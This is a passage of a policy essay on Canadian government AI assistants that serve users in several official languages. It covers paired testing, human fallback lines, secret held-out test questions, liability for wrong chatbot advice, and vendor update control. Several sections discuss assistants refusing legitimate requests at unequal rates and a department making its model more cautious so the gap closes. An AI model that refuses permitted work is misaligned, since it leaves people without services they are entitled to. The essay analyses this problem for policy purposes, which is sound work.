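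People complain about problems they notice. New Brunswick's *2024-2025 Annual Report of the Office of the Commissioner of Official Languages* (2026) discusses complaints about eVisitNB and MyHealthNB, two health platforms on which people could not get service in the language they chose. Those users knew at once that something was wrong. Someone who gets a polite refusal in French can't know that the assistant would have answered if the question had been in English. Complaints can reveal a service that is missing or hard to understand, but finding unequal answers requires paired tests.

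#### A person to turn to

Users of every official language need a way to reach a person, and the assistant should offer it whenever it refuses, isn't sure which province's law applies or gives advice that involves a deadline. The Government of Canada's guide already recommends a non-automated alternative. The specification should also require that this alternative be available in the user's language and that the department publish waiting times for each language. If the English line answers in five minutes and the French one in forty, French speakers are still getting worse service.

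Small governments can at least offer information in other official languages on request, at little cost. The Official Languages Commissioner of the Northwest Territories opens an annual report with an invitation to call to request the information in another official language, printed in English, French, Cree, Gwich'in and several other languages. An assistant could end its answers with a similar invitation, provided that someone who speaks the language returns the call.

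#### Publishing the results

The department should publish its method, its results for each language and a sample of the questions, so that outsiders can challenge them. But published questions soon reach the web and may end up in the next model's training data. A vendor could also tune its model to them. The department should therefore keep perhaps half of the questions secret and replace some of them each year. If a new model scores 95% in French on the published questions and 80% on equally difficult secret ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

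A department could make its secret test questions easy, so the language commissioner or an auditor should have access to all of them. Canadian departments also have to plan for information requests, because the Access to Information Act covers documents about government AI systems. The Act lets an institution withhold details of a test if releasing them would spoil the test, but not simply because the results are embarrassing.

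Canada has a channel for reporting such results, but it is slow. According to the Library of Parliament, institutions selected by the Treasury Board Secretariat review their own performance on official languages every two years. A department could change models several times between reviews, so it should publish results after each full test.

#### When the advice was wrong

The Government of Canada's guide acknowledges that the government could be liable for harmful misinformation from a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

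People who rely on bad advice from a government have a harder time getting a remedy, because officials generally can't promise what a statute doesn't allow. In *Granger* (1986), the Federal Court of Appeal held that a man whom officials had misinformed about unemployment benefits could not claim benefits the law denied him. The government therefore has to decide in advance what it will do for people who rely on bad advice from its chatbot.

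Where the law allows extra time, the remedy can be simple. For example, Service Canada could announce that wrong advice from a government assistant always counts as a reasonable explanation for a late request to reconsider an Employment Insurance decision. Each answer should carry a reference number, so that a claimant who read "30 jours ouvrables" (30 business days) can prove it without a screenshot. Where the law allows no extra time, the department would have to offer money or ask the legislature for the power to make exceptions.

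Departments should also look for people who haven't complained. If a test finds that the French service gave a wrong deadline for six weeks, the department can count the affected conversations, but it can't contact the users if the service is anonymous. The department should instead post a correction in French where users will see it and tell its officers to accept late requests from that period. The fines that Parliament added to the Official Languages Act in 2023 won't help these users, because they apply only to certain transport bodies. According to Lombardo, Burke is still arguing with the Department of Canadian Heritage over whether the fines should cover the airport security authority.

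### Is this affordable for very small languages?

For a language like Gwich'in, qualified people are probably the scarcest resource. An interpreter who spends a month translating test questions can't spend that month in court, where a mistake or delay may do more damage than a bad chatbot answer. Testing every agency's assistant separately in all eleven official languages of the Northwest Territories would be a poor use of interpreters' time.

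Agencies can reduce the work of testing by sharing prompts. Most requests that a model might wrongly refuse are not specific to one department, so all departments could use a common set of a few hundred. Running each prompt several times also reduces the number a team has to translate. Legal questions are harder to share, but a small government could begin with the ten or twenty procedures that people ask about most.

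Another option is to limit the model to choosing from a set of approved answers. A translator and an official could write 100 of them in Gwich'in. The model could still choose the wrong answer, so the agency would have to test its choices. But it couldn't invent a deadline, and its answers would contain the same advice as the approved English ones. Many questions would have no matching answer, though, and would go to a person.

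If an agency can do neither, it should put the money into the telephone service rather than give Gwich'in speakers an untested model just to complete the list of languages. This would be unequal, since English speakers would get instant answers at midnight while Gwich'in speakers would wait for a call. But the evidence on models in low-resource languages is poor enough that a delayed answer from a competent person seems better.

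### What if the vendor controls the updates?

A requirement to test every update means little if the vendor can replace a rented model overnight.

The contract should set most of these requirements. The department should buy access to a fixed version of the model, with enough notice of any replacement to run the full test while the old version stays in service. It should have the right to refuse the new version for a set period, and to end the contract without penalty if the new version fails the test. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a week of testing could leave a dangerous fault open. The department could install these fixes immediately and test the new version within days.

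Canada's federal government has required this kind of access before. Under the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive in force in April 2024, a department using proprietary software for automated decisions had to keep every released version and retain the right to test it for an audit or investigation. The department could also authorise outsiders to test it. A vendor of a leading model is unlikely to hand over copies, but could more easily agree to keep an old version running.

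Smaller governments may lack the bargaining power for even that. They could buy jointly, or use an open model such as Apertus, which they can run on their own computers and change only when they choose. The open model may be less capable, though. Laws also change, so if a department never updates its model, the model will eventually become inaccurate and fail the department's own legal test.

### Why not answer everything in English and translate?

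This shortcut is the most tempting because the model has to get the law right in only one language, and every language group should then receive the same advice.

But translation then exposes speakers of every other language to risks that English speakers don't face. Suppose each translation preserves the important details 98% of the time. If both the question and the answer are translated, about 4% of French conversations would lose something important, compared with none of the English ones. Some of those losses would not change the advice, but the gap could easily exceed a three-point margin. Official translation tools can also make mistakes, as GCtranslate's reported errors show.

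Translation can also remove facts that the answer depends on. A question about "le chômage" may reach the English model as "unemployment", which makes the model more likely to apply American rules. A term from Quebec's civil law may become a common-law term with different legal consequences.

If the specification requires testing the whole service, from the user's question to the final answer, it doesn't need to ban translating French questions into English and the answers back into French. The department can compare this design with answering directly in French and use whichever works better. For a language like Romansh, which models understand much better than they write, translation may be the better choice for now. But if the service fails the French test, the department can't defend it by showing that the English answers were correct, because the French speaker never saw them.

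### Could the test make the better service worse?

A department judged only on the gap between languages can close it by making its assistant worse. Suppose the assistant refuses 6% of legitimate requests in English and 12% in French. The department could lower the French rate to 7%, which would nearly close the gap. It could also make the model more cautious and raise the English rate to 12%, which is probably easier and would close the gap completely. But for every 100,000 legitimate requests in each language, the assistant would then refuse 24,000, compared with 13,000 under the first option.

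The minimum standard prevents this. The second repair fails if the assistant may refuse no more than 8% of legitimate requests in any language. Another rule should bar updates that make the assistant noticeably worse in any language. That rule has to apply separately to harmful and legitimate requests, because an assistant that had been helping people write scam letters in English should refuse more of those requests after the update.

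A harder case is a model whose answers about deadlines are reliable in English but not in French. If the department finds this before launch, it should wait until both languages pass. Launching in English first would repeat the familiar pattern in which French arrives later as a translation, and would remove much of the pressure to finish the French version, even though it would take no existing service away from French speakers.

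After launch, the choice is less clear. Switching off the English answers would take a working service away from English speakers without helping French speakers. It seems better to keep the English answers, send French questions about deadlines to a staffed French line, and announce a date by which the department will either fix the French answers or withdraw the feature in both languages.
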